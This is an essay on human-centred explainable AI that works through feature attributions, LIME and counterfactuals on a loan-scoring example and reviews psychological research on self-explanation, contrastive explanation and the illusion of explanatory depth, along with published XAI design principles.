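# Psychological principles for human-centred explainable AI, and why they are underused

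## What explainable AI produces and how people come to understand

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods and systems meant to help people understand what an AI system does and why. Its first wave came with the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from rules their developers had written. The current wave came with machine learning. A neural network computes its output from a very large number of values adjusted during training, and listing those values would not explain a decision to a patient or a borrower. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has added to the demand for explanations by requiring organisations to give people subject to automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved".

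In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) list five groups who want explanations: developers who need to fix a model, managers deciding whether to adopt one, professionals who take its advice, people affected by its decisions, and regulators. One person's needs also change over time. A doctor wants an overview of a risk-scoring tool when first learning to use it, and later wants the reasons for a particular patient's score.

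Researchers disagree about where to start when designing an explanation. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, would start with the evidence on how people explain and understand things. Judging that proposal requires knowing what XAI methods produce and what psychologists have learned about the people who receive the explanations.

### One refused loan, explained several ways

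Suppose a bank scores loan applications by the formula

score = 0.5 × income − debts + years employed

with income and debts in thousands, and approves every application that scores 12 or more. One applicant earns 30, owes 12 and has worked for 6 years. The score is 15 − 12 + 6 = 9, so the bank refuses. The average applicant earns 40, owes 8 and has worked for 4 years, and scores 20 − 8 + 4 = 16.

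Anyone who can read the formula already has a global explanation, an account of how the system works in general. A local explanation accounts for one decision, in this case the refusal. Some machine-learning models, such as short decision trees and linear regressions, can be read in the same way as the formula. Liao and Varshney put the use of such models in one camp of XAI. In the other camp, the developer chooses an opaque model, often because it performs better or comes ready-made, and adds a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. To see what post-hoc methods do, suppose the bank's formula is sealed in a box, so that people can only enter numbers and read the resulting scores.

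A post-hoc method can still aim at a global account. In distillation, for instance, the developer trains a small decision tree to reproduce the opaque model's outputs and shows people the tree. However, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) observe in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that recent research has leaned towards local accounts. One such account is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in one output. When the score is a weighted sum, each share is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

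| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.5 | 30 | 40 | −5 |
| Debts (thousands) | −1 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Years employed | 1 | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The shares add up to −7, which is exactly the gap between the applicant's 9 and the average of 16.

Nobody knows the weights in a sealed box, so each input's share of the score has to be found by experiment. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular method, borrows its rule from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average applicant, switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how far the score moves each time. Changing income takes the score from 16 to 11, changing debts then takes it to 7, and changing years employed brings it back up to 9. SHAP repeats this for every possible order and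 averages the movements for each input. The order makes no difference for the bank's formula, because its three terms are added together.

The order does matter once inputs interact. Suppose the bank takes another 2 points off anyone who earns under 35 and also owes more than 10. The penalty then counts towards whichever of income and debts is switched later. Averaging over the orders splits it between them, so the shares become −6, −5 and +2 and the score becomes 7. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so for most models a program has to estimate the average or find a shortcut.

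LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Applied to the loan score, with the inputs left in their own units, LIME would recover weights of 0.5 for income, −1 for debts and 1 for years employed. Income now looks like the least important input, although by the shares it was the most important. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the weights measure how fast the score changes with each input, while the shares measure how far each input has moved this applicant's score from the average. A borrower cannot tell from a bar chart labelled "importance" which of the two it shows.

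For images, researchers usually show feature attributions as a saliency map, which highlights regions of the image. Mueller and colleagues describe one way to make such a map, called occlusion, in which researchers cover one part of the image after another and highlight the parts that change the decision when covered.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. The applicant is 3 points short. An income of 36 would have won approval, since 18 − 12 + 6 = 12, and so would debts of 9. So would an income of 32 together with debts of 10, or three more years in work. There are infinitely many such combinations, and algorithms commonly look for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. Paying off 3 thousand is half the sum of earning 6 thousand more, but it may be harder for someone with a promotion due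 and no savings.

Most post-hoc methods approximate the model, so an explanation such as a distilled tree or a local linear fit can differ from what the model computes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches that computation, and some researchers put it before everything else.

### Mental models

Whether the table of shares helps the applicant understand the refusal depends on the applicant. Researchers say an explanation should improve a person's mental model, which is their internal picture of how a system works. Liao and Varshney write that users rely on this model to anticipate what a system will do, and that experience keeps reshaping it, with or without explanations.

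The loan example shows how an accurate explanation can leave someone with a poor mental model. Income has the largest negative share, so the applicant may well conclude that income is what to work on. Raising it by 3 thousand lifts the score to 10.5, and the bank refuses again. If the applicant had used the same 3 thousand to pay off debts, the bank would have approved the loan. The applicant mistook the table's comparison with the average for advice about what to do next.

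An experimenter has to elicit a person's mental model to find out what it contains. Mueller and colleagues mention direct tests of knowledge and studies in which people explain why an AI system might fail. An experimenter could also ask the applicant to predict the score at an income of 33.

### Learners who explain to themselves

Three findings about how people reach understanding recur in the arguments over XAI. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues studied eight students with no college physics who worked through chapters of a physics textbook over several weeks. The students thought aloud while studying three worked examples on Newton's laws, then solved 19 problems.

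Worked examples leave a lot out. In one, a block hangs from three strings, and the textbook treats the knot where the strings meet as "the body" without explaining why. The reason is that the forces on the knot must sum to zero, which makes the problem solvable. A student who wants to use the method elsewhere has to work that out. Doing so is self-explanation, the learner's own effort to make sense of material, regardless of what explanation came with it.

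Chi and colleagues split the students at the median by their problem-solving scores. The stronger four averaged 82 per cent and the weaker four 46 per cent. While studying, the stronger students had produced 15.9 explanations of the physics per example, compared with 4.3 for the weaker students. About 5 of the stronger students' explanations per example drew on Newton's laws, compared with fewer than one of the weaker students'. When studying the equation of motion for a pulley, one of the weaker students remarked that the acceleration was due to gravity and moved on. One of the stronger students described the equation as "adding them together and seeing if there is anything left over", the remainder being the force that accelerates the block.

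Some alternative explanations don't fit the study's data. The better students weren't just more talkative, because both groups talked about equally while solving problems. They also hadn't learned Newton's laws better beforehand. The researchers divided the laws into 12 components, and just before the examples both groups could state 5.5 of them on average. Study time is harder to rule out, since the better students spent 13 minutes on each example and the others about 7. Chi and colleagues reply that this difference doesn't show what the students did with the time, which is reasonable but not conclusive. The design is a larger weakness. The study had eight participants, the researchers grouped them by outcome, and nobody was required to explain anything, so able students may simply be more likely to explain.

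Chi and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in 1994. According to Matuschak's published reading notes, they prompted one group to explain a text to themselves after every sentence and had the other group read it twice to keep study time equal. The prompted group did better at both recalling the material and applying it to new tasks.

Like a worked example, the loan applicant's table gives steps and results but omits the conditions under which they hold, such as the fact that the comparison is with an average applicant. If the physics findings apply here, what the applicant does with the table matters as much as what the bank's software puts in it. They may not apply fully, because a borrower has only a letter, without the weeks of study and set of problems the students had.

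### Why this and not that?

Everyday why-questions usually contain a comparison, often an unspoken one. Someone who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" may be comparing the refusal with the approval they expected, a colleague's approval, or the loan they got last year. A good answer for one comparison can be useless for another. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The idea came into XAI largely through Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, according to Mueller and colleagues. They add that contrasts are informative because they work like experiments. If only one thing varies and the result changes, that thing made the difference.

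The shares in the loan table also explain a contrast, why the applicant scored 9 rather than 16, but few applicants would ask about that. Suppose that the colleague earns 32, owes 6, has worked for 4 years and so scored 14. Compared with the colleague, the applicant's shares are −1 for income, −6 for debts and +2 for years employed. Debts are now the main reason, though neither the formula nor the applicant has changed. The main reason depends on the comparison, and in an ordinary feature attribution the software's designer chooses the comparison.

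Liao and Varshney describe a study in which Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers about the questions that users ask about 16 machine-learning applications. The researchers sorted more than 50 questions into nine categories. Two of the categories are contrastive: why the system did not make a different prediction, and how to change a case to get a different prediction. Another is a plain "why?", which a defender of the contrastive view would read as a question with its comparison left out. Other categories, such as questions about the system's accuracy and the data behind it, have little to do with contrast. The interviews are evidence that people want contrasts, but they do not show how often, since designers were reporting on users, or whether people understand more once they get one.

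### Feeling that one understands

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the method. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote out, step by step, how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. A later calculation from two of the original studies found a drop of about half a standard deviation.

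Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, recalls that people asked to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle might come up with only one or two correct components. People overestimated their understanding less for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the effect. They are especially prone to overestimating their understanding of mechanisms, which XAI methods are usually meant to explain.

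The effect has been replicated, but its cause is disputed. The usual explanation is that trying to explain how a zipper works exposes gaps in what people know about zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered experiments and again found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something. These people also lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Two of the experiments included people who explained nothing, to help rule out the possibility that second ratings fall anyway. More people seem to have dropped out when they had to write an explanation, which makes that comparison somewhat less reliable, although the effect was smaller in the experiment with the more uneven dropout. If Meyers and colleagues are right, a user who becomes less sure after trying to explain an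 AI system may have found a particular gap in their understanding, or may just have become less confident in their understanding generally.

Another source of the illusion is confusing knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works inside. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 devices. Half saw a photograph of each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed. Ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7 in the first group and 4.22 in the second, and the first group's were higher for 40 of the devices. The photographs of exposed parts gave more information about the devices but left people feeling that they understood them less. The study measured feelings of understanding and did not test knowledge, so the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate. But the result shows that presentation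 alone can easily change such ratings, which is a problem for developers who judge an explanation by asking users whether they now understand. Mueller and colleagues warn that more explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding of it.

Keil is less gloomy about shallow knowledge than one might expect. Scientists also have gaps in their knowledge, and they manage by deferring to the right colleagues. Most researchers who use brain scans to study cognition have only a modest technical grasp of how the scanner's signals become results, but they have good reason to trust the people who understand the process. In Keil's account, laypeople also rely on a sense of who would know. Arguably, then, a borrower does not always need to understand the mechanism, and sometimes needs to know whom to ask and whether to believe the answer.

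### What should the designer start from?

Mueller and colleagues complain that builders of new "explainable" systems tend to assert what makes a good explanation, for example that it should be simple, and then build an algorithm to implement it, without evidence that the assertion is justified or that the system helps anyone. They want designers to start instead from principles about people, drawn from the kind of research just described, and then choose or build algorithms that follow those principles. This is one version of human-centred XAI, which means XAI designed and judged by what its users need, understand and do.

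Some researchers start from the model and object that an explanation can suit its audience perfectly and still misdescribe the computation. In the loan case, they would first ask whether the explanation matches the formula, and perhaps why the bank needs a black box at all. Others start from the work or the decision, and would first ask what the applicant can do about a refusal, or what a loan officer has to decide and how the officer could catch a mistake. A psychologist would ask what the applicant already believes about the bank's scoring and what comparison the applicant has in mind when asking the question, and might let the applicant try out different incomes and debts before offering any explanation.

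## The case for starting from the psychology of explanation

Both psychologists and computer scientists make this case. Shane Mueller and Elizabeth Veinott, at Michigan Technological University, study how people work with machines. Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying how experts such as weather forecasters and firefighters reason. William Clancey and Tim Miller are computer scientists, and Clancey built some of the first programs meant to teach people what an expert system knew.

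Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation succeeds only if someone understands something because of it.
2. Understanding is a mental process, and psychologists already know some of its regularities.
3. So designers should start from those regularities and then choose or build algorithms to fit them.

Mueller and colleagues support the first premise by describing explanation as a process in which two parties reach common ground. On this view, no sentence or picture is an explanation in itself. The bank's table of shares becomes an explanation only when the applicant learns something from it.

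Those two premises don't establish the conclusion on their own, because a developer could accept both and still build a display on a hunch, try it on users and keep whatever works. The psychologists must also show that hunches are unreliable and that testing alone won't correct them in time. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the experts who best understand a model are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, called this "the inmates running the asylum", after a book on software design, and checked a small sample of papers to show how little XAI researchers drew on social science. Mueller and colleagues observe that usability tests often come too late to tell designers what to build.

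The point about timing is the weaker of the two, because a team that can show three versions of a screen to fifty users within a week needs theory less. But someone still has to design those versions, and a week of testing may not reveal that all three rest on the same mistaken idea of what users want to know.

The second premise also needs some qualification. *Explaining explanation, part 2* (Hoffman, Mueller and Klein, 2017) surveys research on causal reasoning and emphasises how varied its forms and purposes are. Designers will mostly find tendencies in this literature that hold under particular conditions, and will have to work out whether those conditions hold for their users.

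### Programs that printed their rules

Mueller and colleagues complain that XAI developers have often ignored more than 40 years of research on explanation, beginning with expert systems. MYCIN, the best known of these, came out of Stanford in the 1970s and used several hundred if-then rules to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. When MYCIN requested information, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was evaluating. This explanation was faithful because the program was actually using that rule.

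Clancey then built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules, and found that the rules made poor teaching material. One of them ruled out the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. It didn't give the reason, that the drug discolours developing teeth, so a student could memorise the rule but not judge when to break it. Another rule checked the patient's age before checking for alcoholism. This order kept the program from asking whether a small child drank, but students had to guess the reason for it. In the early 1980s Clancey responded with NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy of diagnosis separately from the medical facts so that the program could state its current goal at each point.

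William Swartout found a similar gap in a program at MIT that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could describe each step by translating its own code into English, but it couldn't justify the steps, because the programmers hadn't included the medical reasons in the code. To fix this, Swartout built XPLAIN, a system that generated the advice program from a store of medical knowledge and kept a record of how it had done so. XPLAIN could then use the record to justify a step.

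Other researchers tried to make explanation a dialogue. Miller describes Alison Cawsey's EDGE, a system from the early 1990s that kept a model of what each user knew. EDGE asked users whether they knew something, or treated a request for clarification as a sign that they didn't, and used this to choose what to explain next. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris built a system that recorded the intended effect of each utterance on the listener, so that it could try something else after a misunderstanding.

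In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) list the difficulties that emerged from research on expert systems, tutoring programs and software assistants, and they expect today's developers to recognise them. Users needed both global and local explanations, and they wanted the reasons behind a procedure as well as the procedure itself. They misread explanations and had no way to clear up the misunderstanding. They often preferred to pursue their own goals instead of following advice, and help systems could annoy them. Sometimes one mistake led to another until the user could no longer put things right.

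The bank's table of shares has the same defect as MYCIN's rules. It shows the applicant that debts took 4 points off the score, but not why a thousand of debt should count for twice as much as a thousand of income. Clancey and Swartout could write the missing reasons into their programs because doctors knew them, but perhaps nobody knows why a neural network weighs its inputs as it does.

Miller suspects that this difference also explains why recent XAI is less interactive than the early systems. Researchers have focused on simplifying opaque models, while systems built from explicit rules and goals lend themselves more naturally to dialogue. The early remedies also received little testing. Miller calls the evaluation of EDGE anecdotal, with few participants and no formal comparison. The history is therefore good evidence that the problems are real and persistent, but much weaker evidence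 that any particular remedy works.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller's survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science supplies many of the regularities that the second premise relies on. Miller believed most AI researchers didn't know about its four main findings.

The first is that explanations are contrastive. Miller shows why this is useful with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why a picture shows a fly and not a beetle, the program can answer that the creature has five eyes and a beetle has two. It can leave out the legs, because flies and beetles both have six. The contrast in the question limits the answer to the differences, and it also indicates which part of the model the person has not understood. Miller complains that most XAI systems that accept such questions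 give two complete explanations and leave the person to find the difference.

Some philosophers disagree that all why-questions imply a contrast. Miller reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think some people ask "why?" because they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. Those people need an unbroken chain of causes, and a contrast would give them too little.

The second finding is that people select causes, with certain biases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, which a later analysis broke down into more than 20 events and 30 causes. Anyone explaining the accident would name one or two. People tend to pick causes that are abnormal. They say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, and don't mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. They also prefer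 deliberate causes to accidental ones. In one experiment, participants rated ice on a road as a better explanation of a crash when someone had deliberately sprayed water there than when the water came from a storm.

People also prefer simple explanations, sometimes too strongly. Tania Lombrozo described to participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Many chose the single disease even when the figures made the combination more likely, and they switched only when the combination was much more likely. In a later review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo concludes that people rely on simplicity and breadth especially when they have no direct evidence about probabilities.

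It isn't obvious that a machine should cater to these preferences. Miller suggests that a system meant to gain a person's trust might give simplicity as much weight as likelihood, or more, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if it leads people to act in a positive way. This proposal is uncomfortable when the system belongs to a bank, which would like applicants to accept refusals without complaint. Miller does count truth among the conditions of a good explanation, but defines it to include facts that the recipient only considers likely.

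The third finding is that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why they got only 50 per cent on an exam. Telling the student that most of the class scored about 50 won't help much. Explaining why most of the class did badly is better, and explaining what went wrong in the student's own answers is better still. The example is persuasive for the student's question, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on a system's diagnosis still needs to know how often the system is wrong.

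The last finding is that explaining is social. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) treats an explanation as a turn in a conversation, subject to the usual rules. Miller traces those rules to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say what they believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and speak clearly. In an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Some believed that this person already knew about George, and others believed that the person knew about the fight. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener had not heard.

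Miller concludes that finding and displaying the causes of a decision is only part of explaining it, and often the easiest part, because a program has access to its own workings. A feature attribution does only this part, so someone still has to choose which causes to present, based on what the person receiving the explanation asked and already knows.

Most of the experiments in the survey show how people explain, or which explanations they prefer. Far fewer show that people understand more when an explanation follows these patterns. People readily overrate their own understanding, so an explanation could match every preference in the survey and still teach them little. The survey therefore supports the second premise better as a claim about what people expect than as a claim about how they learn.

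### Delivering an explanation or helping someone reach one

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded much of the recent work through a programme that invited proposals on XAI in 2016 and ran until 2021. It also funded research by Mueller, Hoffman, Klein and Clancey, so their criticism of the programme's early model of explanation comes from inside the programme.

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a companion paper from an overlapping team, describes that early model. In this model, users first receive instruction and form a mental model of the task and the system. They then work with the system, read the explanations it generates, and refine their mental model. Their performance then improves, and they come to trust the system appropriately. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues contrast this sequence with a loop in which users explain the system to themselves.

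| | Early model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Instruction gives the user a mental model | The user starts self-explaining from the first instruction |
| What the system provides | A finished explanation | Material that the user can explain with |
| How understanding improves | The user takes in the explanation | The user revises earlier beliefs while trying to make sense of the system |
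| Role of performance | The result of understanding | A source of new things to explain, which sends the user round again |

In the early model, the bank sends the loan applicant the table of shares, and the applicant reads it. A researcher would then check whether the table meets the usual standards for a good explanation, and whether the applicant finds it satisfying, understands it, and makes better decisions afterwards.

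In the revised model, the bank might add a calculator that scores any figures the applicant types in. An applicant who expects 3 thousand more income to be enough can now see at once that it isn't. This would make sense if each thousand of debt counted for more than each thousand of income, and the score is indeed high enough for approval when the 3 thousand goes towards debts instead. If so, 2 thousand more income and 2 thousand less debt should add 1 point and 2 points respectively, which would also be just enough. When the applicant enters these changes, the score is exactly 12.

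Hoffman, Miller and Clancey (2022) argue in *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* that this kind of reasoning, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce called abduction, is the best model for XAI. In abduction, someone notices something surprising, finds a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The applicant's last check was worth making because abduction yields only a suspicion.

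When users don't understand, a developer who believes the first model will rewrite the explanation, while one who believes the second may leave it alone and add examples of the system failing or a way for users to try things out.

*Measures for explainable AI* says the early model was meant as a guide to what researchers should measure and when, and concedes that the diagram is "deficient" as an account of the mind. But Hoffman, Miller and Clancey find that much XAI research assumes something like it anyway. Mueller and colleagues call this assumption "spoon feeding".

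Some of the evidence for the revised model comes from people explaining things outside the laboratory. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) examined 73 archival cases of explaining and were particularly interested in those about complex systems or technologies. They derived separate models of global explaining and of local explaining, which starts when a device does something surprising. In their account, the explainer considers the learner's perspective and knowledge and finds out whether the learner is satisfied.

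Hoffman and colleagues add that people often mixed the two kinds of explaining. People describing how a system worked cited particular instances, and people explaining one event added a generalisation. XAI researchers usually treat local and global explanations as separate products, but a developer who followed these cases would combine them. The bank's letter might give the applicant's own figures and add that, in general, debts count for twice as much as income.

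The study of 73 cases is useful because it shows what people do when they explain, which few researchers had examined. It was not an experiment, so it doesn't establish that the learners understood more than they would have from a printed sheet. Asking learners whether they are satisfied is a doubtful test, for the same reason that ratings of understanding are.

Self-explanation can also go wrong. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* names three conditions for a truthful understanding of a model: the explanation must be of good quality, be complete, and fit or correct the user's mental model. If any condition fails, users may rationalise what they see. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, by Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, describes judging plausibility as gauging whether it makes sense that an event could have happened as it did. A wrong story can pass that test. Without the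 calculator, the loan applicant could have come up with a sensible story about income and never found the mistake.

The revised model is also harder to refute than the one it replaces. If users fail to understand a system, the model's defenders can always say the users did too little explaining of their own. To test the model, researchers have to vary how much explaining users do and measure what they understand afterwards.

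### Do findings about people carry over to machines?

Much of this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people, and a machine is a very different explainer. An article from Warwick Business School argues that people share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history, so when a colleague justifies a decision, others can assume that the justification reflects some of the reasoning behind it. The article warns that a large language model can produce a justification that sounds just as sincere but has no reliable connection with the computation that led to its answer. If people's habits of explaining depend on what they have in common, those habits may mislead them when the explainer is a machine.

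Part of the reply is that the person receiving the explanation hasn't changed. Chi and colleagues' physics students were learning from a textbook, and the people who overrated their understanding of zippers were thinking about a device, so neither result depends on a human explainer with a mind like the learner's. Someone reading the bank's table has to fill in what it leaves out, whether a person or a machine produced it.

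Miller replies that people treat machines much as they treat each other. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the participants described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller agrees with Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people will therefore expect machines to explain themselves in the terms people use for human behaviour, such as beliefs and goals.

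Research on software gives some support for this. Joost Broekens and colleagues tested explanations from programs that choose their actions by reasoning about beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants preferred to hear the goal when a single action was enough to reach it, and they also valued hearing what the program would do next when the action was part of a longer sequence. Miller notes that this resembles what psychologists have found about explanations of human action.

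Those programs had goals to report, but the bank's formula has none, so telling the applicant what the software "wanted" would be false, even though people expect that kind of explanation. Miller therefore thinks these findings are most promising for systems that already represent goals and beliefs, or whose workings developers can easily describe that way. For a model that only classifies or scores, the argument from Heider and Simmel gives designers reason to expect misunderstandings but little guidance on what to say.

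So the objection has to be tested one finding at a time. Miller, for example, cites the dilution effect as a reason to keep explanations short. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People made less extreme predictions when the description also contained irrelevant details. In a follow-up, the researchers told some participants that the details had been chosen at random, and the effect disappeared. It had depended on people assuming that a speaker includes things for a reason. A cluttered table of shares may therefore have the same effect only if people think the bank's software chose what to put in it.

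The finding that people want only one or two causes is also harder to apply when the explainer is an AI system. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (how accurately they described the recommender) and completeness (how many of the underlying causes they covered). By Miller's account, participants formed the best mental models from explanations that were both sound and complete, although these took more effort relative to their benefit. Completeness mattered more than soundness, and sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and prompted more requests for clarification. A listener picking the next song may be happy with a single reason, but these participants were trying to work out how the recommender behaved, and trimming the explanations to one or two causes would have made that harder.

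## The principles psychologists have proposed

Designers of user interfaces have long worked from short lists of principles, such as Apple's Human Interface Guidelines, which they can consult before there is a product to test. Mueller and colleagues wanted something similar for XAI and published 14 principles in 2021. Hoffman and colleagues, a team with four of the same members, published 12 in 2023. Mueller and colleagues expect methods that worked in one setting to fail in others, and they want any strong conclusion to rest on tests with a system's intended users doing their actual work. Hoffman and colleagues suggest reading their principles as "cautionary tales" or, more strongly, as things a developer has to consider.

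The 2023 paper doesn't explain how its list relates to the earlier one, but most of the connections are clear from the wording. The table shows how many principles in each list cover each subject.

| Subject | 2021 list | 2023 list | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining is a process, not a property of a text or picture | 1 | None, though the idea recurs under exploration and interaction | Definition |
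| People explain things to themselves | 2 (self-explanation, changing earlier beliefs) | 1 | Claim about people |
| Explaining is exploring | None | 1 | Advice based on a claim about learning |
| Trust keeps changing | None, only a remark under transparency | 1 | Claim about people |
| Transparency is not enough | 1 | None | Claim about people |
| Surprise and other triggers create the need | 1 | 1 | Claim about people |
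| The best explanation depends on context | 1 | 2 (the user's needs, the goals of the work) | Claim about people |
| Explaining is never a one-off | 1 | 1 | Claim about people and software |
| People may not engage with explanations | None | 1 | Claim about people |
| Differences and contrasts help | 1 | 1 | Claim about people |
| Build whole systems and combine methods | 2 | None | Advice on design |
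| Aim for understanding, expect varied effects, measure them | 3 | None | Advice based on a claim about people |
| Real work is the test | 1 | 2 (realistic tasks, representative users) | Advice on method |
| Find out how users reasoned | None | 1 | Advice on method |

The last column matters for testing the lists, because an experiment could refute the claim that contrasts help people but not the advice to measure what an explanation does.

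### What explaining is

Hoffman and colleagues put self-explanation first and call it the golden rule of XAI. They cite Chi's research on physics students and the 73 cases of explaining that Klein and colleagues collected. They accept that the effort may be brief and superficial, and that some users don't care how a system works and want to get on with their job. This makes their claim that all explanation involves self-explanation very hard to refute, because even a glance at the screen could count.

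A designer who accepts the principle would choose material based on what users can work out from it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend showing people what happens when the system fails or is close to its limits. They mention an image classifier that mistook a turtle for a rifle. No person would make that mistake, so anyone who sees it has reason to think the classifier doesn't recognise objects the way people do.

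The 2021 list had a separate principle about changing earlier beliefs, which the later list includes under self-explanation. Both papers use terms from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. People assimilate new information when they fit it into what they already believe, and accommodate it when they change their beliefs to fit. A refused borrower who thinks income decides everything can easily assimilate a table in which income has the largest negative share, but has to accommodate the news that paying off 3 thousand of debt would have secured the loan and earning 3 thousand more would not. The designer should try to find out what people believe before explaining anything, for instance by asking applicants which figure they think counted most. Hoffman and colleagues admit that this "may be asking a lot" of developers who don't think of XAI as a form of tutoring.

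In the older principle, Mueller and colleagues wrote that explanation can activate a fast form of learning that bypasses slow trial and error. They called this System 2, a label psychologists normally use for slow, deliberate thought. The claim does not reappear in 2023.

The principle that explaining is exploring is new, although Mueller and colleagues had already listed "explorable" among the features that researchers recommend. Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Dewey's theory of inquiry and to research on tutoring software. They argue that designers shouldn't force people to adopt the AI system's own model of a problem, which may be quite unlike a human one. They also say that explanations that don't encourage people to discover patterns can impair learning, but they cite nothing at that point to support this strong empirical claim. A designer who believed it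 would let users change inputs and predict the results.

This principle also includes the first item on the 2021 list, that being an explanation is not a property of statements, visualisations or examples. The team had held this view since at least 2018, when Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues called being an explanation "an interaction" in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. The item is a definition, so a developer could reject it without disputing any fact about people. In practice, it stops developers from declaring a system explainable just because it produces a certain kind of chart.

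The two lists agree on trust, but the 2021 list covers it in a few sentences at the end of the principle on transparency, and the 2023 list turns those sentences into a separate principle. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people at work always feel a shifting mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and that reliance can collapse when a system fails in a way no human would. They cite earlier research on trust in automation, some of it their own. Early XAI researchers had assumed that a good explanation would bring a user's trust to the right level and that it would stay there. If trust keeps shifting, a designer would measure it repeatedly instead of once at the end. The goal also changes, because an explanation that makes a loan officer trust the bank's formula less may be a success if the officer now knows which applicants it handles badly.

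No later principle replaces the rest of the transparency principle. Mueller and colleagues complained that people misuse the word "transparent", since a transparent thing is one you cannot see, and proposed "apparent" instead. Their objection includes a claim that researchers can test, which is that someone may be able to see exactly how an algorithm works and still not understand it. If the bank printed its formula on every refusal letter, many applicants would still not know what to do next.

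### When people need explanations, and which people

Many early XAI displays had a permanent panel listing the reasons for each output. Both lists include the objection that people don't need explanations all the time. Something has to trigger the need, typically surprise or a goal that the person is struggling to reach. Mueller and colleagues cite Brian Lim and Anind Dey's work on software, and Hoffman and colleagues add research on curiosity and interviews with people who use or manage AI systems.

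Other researchers have found much the same. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) reports what pairs of participants asked while watching an AI agent play the strategy game StarCraft. About half of their questions about why the agent did or didn't do something came from an unexpected event or the absence of an expected one. Two pairs asked no such questions and made remarks such as "This is a standard build." *Questioning the AI* (2020), which reports Liao and collaborators' interviews with designers of AI products, also finds that why-questions tended to follow a surprising or abnormal event.

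The StarCraft result also means that about half of the questions had some other origin. The psychologists allow for this with a table of triggers. The 2018 version had ten questions, including "How do I use it?", "What will it do next?" and "Why didn't it do z?" The 2023 version has 14, adding questions about how the system will help the user do a better job, what its limits are, what to do if one distrusts it, and how to repair or improve it. The table is a useful reminder of what an explanation may have to cover, but it is weaker as a theory of triggers. Surprise helps predict when people will want an explanation, but if every question counts as a trigger, the principle amounts to little more than the claim that people want explanations when they have questions.

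A designer could follow the principle by having the system detect outputs that are likely to surprise people and explain those. Hoffman and colleagues expect future progress to come from such systems. Mueller and colleagues point out that an algorithm may struggle to anticipate the right moment to explain, and suggest that it is easier to let users ask. Neither team shows that a permanent explanation panel does harm, and Hoffman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the lost screen space affects performance.

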